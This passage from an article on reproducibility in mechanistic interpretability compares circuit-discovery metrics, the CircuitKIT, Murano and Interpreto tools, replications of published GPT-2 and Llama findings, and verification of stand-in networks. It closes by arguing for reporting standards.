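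CD-T scores well on both tests without finding any of the 15 heads. Twelve of its top 15 components are MLPs, which the published circuit leaves out. Either that circuit is incomplete or different sets of components can pass the same tests, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

With EAP-IG on six model families and two tasks, scores ranged from 0.91 to 1.00 under patching and from 0.24 to 1.00 under zero-ablation. The gap was larger for a spreadsheet of harmful and harmless requests. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the circuit for refusing harmful requests recovered 85% of the refusal behaviour under patching. When everything outside the circuit was set to zero, the score was −2.61, meaning the remaining network leaned further towards complying with harmful requests than the full model does with harmless ones.

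A faithful circuit was not necessarily a useful guide for changing a model. Seth and colleagues pruned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters by removing the 30% of components that each method ranked lowest. On a set of yes/no questions, the model kept 99% of its accuracy with IBCircuit's ranking, 57% with EAP-IG's and 52% with a random one. Across ten ranking methods, those with higher patching scores tended to produce worse results (a correlation of −0.78). The test used one model, one task and one random seed, so the exact correlation may not hold elsewhere. In another experiment, fine-tuning only a circuit's parameters worked no better on average than fine-tuning a random selection of the same size.

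The paper also shows how much a rerun depends on unstated settings. Its table gives EAP-IG a zero-ablation score of 0.70 on GPT-2 and IOI, but a sample printout for the same method, model and task gives an ablation score of 0.33. Circuit size probably explains the difference, because the printout lists a circuit size of 46, about 30% of GPT-2's 156 heads and MLPs, whereas the experiments kept about 70%. The short run file above does not set the circuit size, random seed or replacement value, so it would not be enough to reproduce either score.

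CircuitKIT's licence allows free use for research, education and audits but forbids commercial use. The tool depends on version 2 of TransformerLens, although its developers plan to support version 3.

### Murano's pipelines and what they save

Murano, which Bayat Makou and others at the Technical University of Darmstadt released in August 2026, covers a wider range of experiments. A study in Murano is a list of steps that load prompts, record activations, attribute a behaviour, intervene or evaluate. Each step declares the named results it needs and produces. For example, one step stores the prompts under `prompts`, and a later step reads them and stores its output under `logit_lens`. Murano can check before a run that every step will have its inputs, so that a missing or misplaced step doesn't waste hours of computing.

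Steps also share one way of naming parts of a model. The address `L5.self_attn.h3.Q@p-1` refers to the query of attention head 3 in layer 5 at the last token. Not every step accepts every kind of address, and only one currently accepts the "Q" part.

Murano can save the named results, so another researcher can inspect the prompts and activations behind a graph. It skips data types it cannot save, usually with a warning. Bayat Makou and colleagues explain that the settings stay in the step objects rather than in the shared results, so a rerun also needs the software versions and the script that created the steps.

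When Bai and colleagues reran interpretability research, one correlation came out differently because an AI research agent had used only a subset of the examples. If the original examples had been saved, a reader could have found the cause without guessing.

### Two earlier studies, repeated in Murano

Murano's developers repeated parts of two published studies. For IOI, they replaced the output of each attention head in GPT-2 with its output on a corrupt prompt:

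| Finding | Original study | Murano |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that most favour the right name | three heads | the same three |
| Heads that most oppose it | two heads | the same two |
| How often the tested heads promote the name they attend to | 100% | 96–100% |
| Effect of changing these heads' queries through earlier heads | reported | present in two of three heads |

In the last row, the change reduced the logit difference for two heads by 29% and 23% of the gap between clean and corrupt prompts, but raised it by 5% for the third. Mean ablation of all three helpful heads together should have lowered the logit difference, but it rose slightly, from 3.48 to 3.52. The published circuit includes "backup" heads, which may have taken over. Someone who ran only this second test could have concluded that the three heads do not matter.

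The other study, by Marks and Tegmark, looked for a "truth direction" in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. The direction is the model's average activation on true statements minus its average on false ones. Adding it to the activations while the model reads a false statement should make the model more likely to call the statement true. A score of 1 means that the intervention closes the whole gap between false and true statements. The original study reported 0.85, and Murano gave 0.88. Subtracting the direction from true statements gave 0.98 in Murano, compared with 0.97 in the original study. The accuracy of simple classifiers trained on the activations matched less closely, with a difference of 10.5 percentage points in the worst of 24 comparisons.

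These results closely match the main findings, but Murano's own developers chose the studies and wrote the new code. They state that their case studies do not directly evaluate reproducibility. A stronger test would be to give the saved pipelines to another group and see whether it gets the same numbers. By the developers' count, the main IOI experiment takes 17 statements of code in Murano and 35 in NNsight. Shorter code is easier to check, though some of the code has only moved into the library.

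### Interpreto for words and concepts

Interpreto, from December 2025, covers attribution and concept methods but not circuits. Its ten attribution methods score the words of a prompt by their influence on the output, and it includes two tests of the scores' faithfulness. Its concept methods look for recurring patterns in a model's activations, label them and estimate how much each one affects the output.

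Poché and colleagues warn that similar scores from different attribution methods can mean different things. For example, in the two-part network, the gradient of the output is 1 for both a and b, so a method that reports gradients gives them equal scores. Interpreto's default option multiplies each gradient by its input, which gives 5 for a and +1 or −1 for b, so a looks more important.

Concept labels are even harder to reproduce. In one example, Interpreto found 20 patterns in a small Qwen model and asked GPT-4.1-nano to name them. Several labels are near duplicates, such as "Entity Names" and "Entity References". The labels depend on the labelling model and its instructions, so a rerun needs access to both. Poché and colleagues point out that when a concept makes no sense, it is hard to tell whether the model, the search for patterns or the label is at fault.

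### Could researchers write an explanation as a property?

Verifiers can share queries because a property has an exact meaning. Some claims about circuits could be made equally exact. For the two-part network, one such claim is that b alone reproduces the output to within 0.1 on every input when a is replaced by its mean. This claim is true, but it would be false if a were replaced by zero. A claim about a language model would also have to specify the prompts, the metric, the token positions, the averaging method, and whether the circuit consists of components or connections.

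VNN-LIB 2.0 can refer to values inside a network but has no command for replacing them. One could build the ablated network as a second ONNX file and use a verifier to compare the two networks' outputs.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, have verified a related kind of claim. Researchers often explain part of a language model through a simpler stand-in network whose units, called features, have readable labels such as "pathogen". Ladner and Althoff call the stand-in faithful if

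|original(h) − stand-in(h)| ≤ δ

for every number in the output and every activation h in a region around a given sentence. They join the two networks into one that computes the difference, and a verifier then searches for the smallest δ it can prove.

For layer 1 of GPT-2, the proven error bound δ was typically below 1 for one kind of stand-in, which is about how much the model's own activations moved when the wording changed. The bounds were much larger for later layers, and attacks confirmed that the errors there were real rather than a result of loose bounds. Training the stand-in with verification in mind reduced the proven δ by about 90% in the layer tested.

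This is the nearest thing so far to a property language for explanations, but it works on one layer at a time and covers only the numbers. A stand-in can match its layer exactly while the label "pathogen" is wrong, and no verifier can check a label without a formal definition of it. The labels can also be unstable. When an attack replaced one word with a synonym, the overlap between the 20 strongest features before and after fell to 0.27 in the worst layer of one GPT-2 stand-in, which means that only eight or nine of the 20 remained. (Some of this instability belongs to GPT-2, which changed its own prediction after 21% of such replacements.)

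Interpretability researchers also have no agreed test of whether an explanation is correct. A verifier's counterexample proves that a property fails, but nothing comparable shows whether CD-T's circuit or the published one correctly explains how GPT-2 handles IOI.

### Standards now or later

Adopting standards now would most help people who rely on explanations but can't judge the methods behind them. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their different methods had made them impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues point to MIAME, a biology standard that lists the minimum a paper must report about a microarray experiment. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, finds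 that interpretability methods still use incompatible metrics and that papers often say too little about reproducibility. VNN-LIB 1.0 shows the risk of delay, since tools read its files differently during the years it had no written grammar.

There is also a good argument for waiting, since nobody knows which score should become the standard. Lan and colleagues accept that good practice is still unclear and want any guidelines to stay open to revision. They also worry that a checklist could make weak studies look rigorous. If the field had made zero-ablation faithfulness its official score, developers would now be optimising their tools for a measure that, by Geng's test, often ranks the worse circuit higher.

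The argument for waiting is much stronger for a standard score than for a reporting standard. Journals could require papers to state the prompts, metric, ablation, circuit size and software versions without deciding which choices are best. Miller and colleagues already ask researchers to describe their procedure precisely, and tools such as CircuitKIT and Murano could fill in much of this information automatically.

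CircuitKIT and Murano would need a common format to make studies easier to rerun and compare across the two tools. CircuitKIT builds on TransformerLens and stores circuits in its own files, while Murano builds on nnterp and uses its own formats for addresses and results. Neither paper describes a way to load the other tool's files, so a researcher who wants to test a CircuitKIT circuit in Murano will probably have to write a converter.
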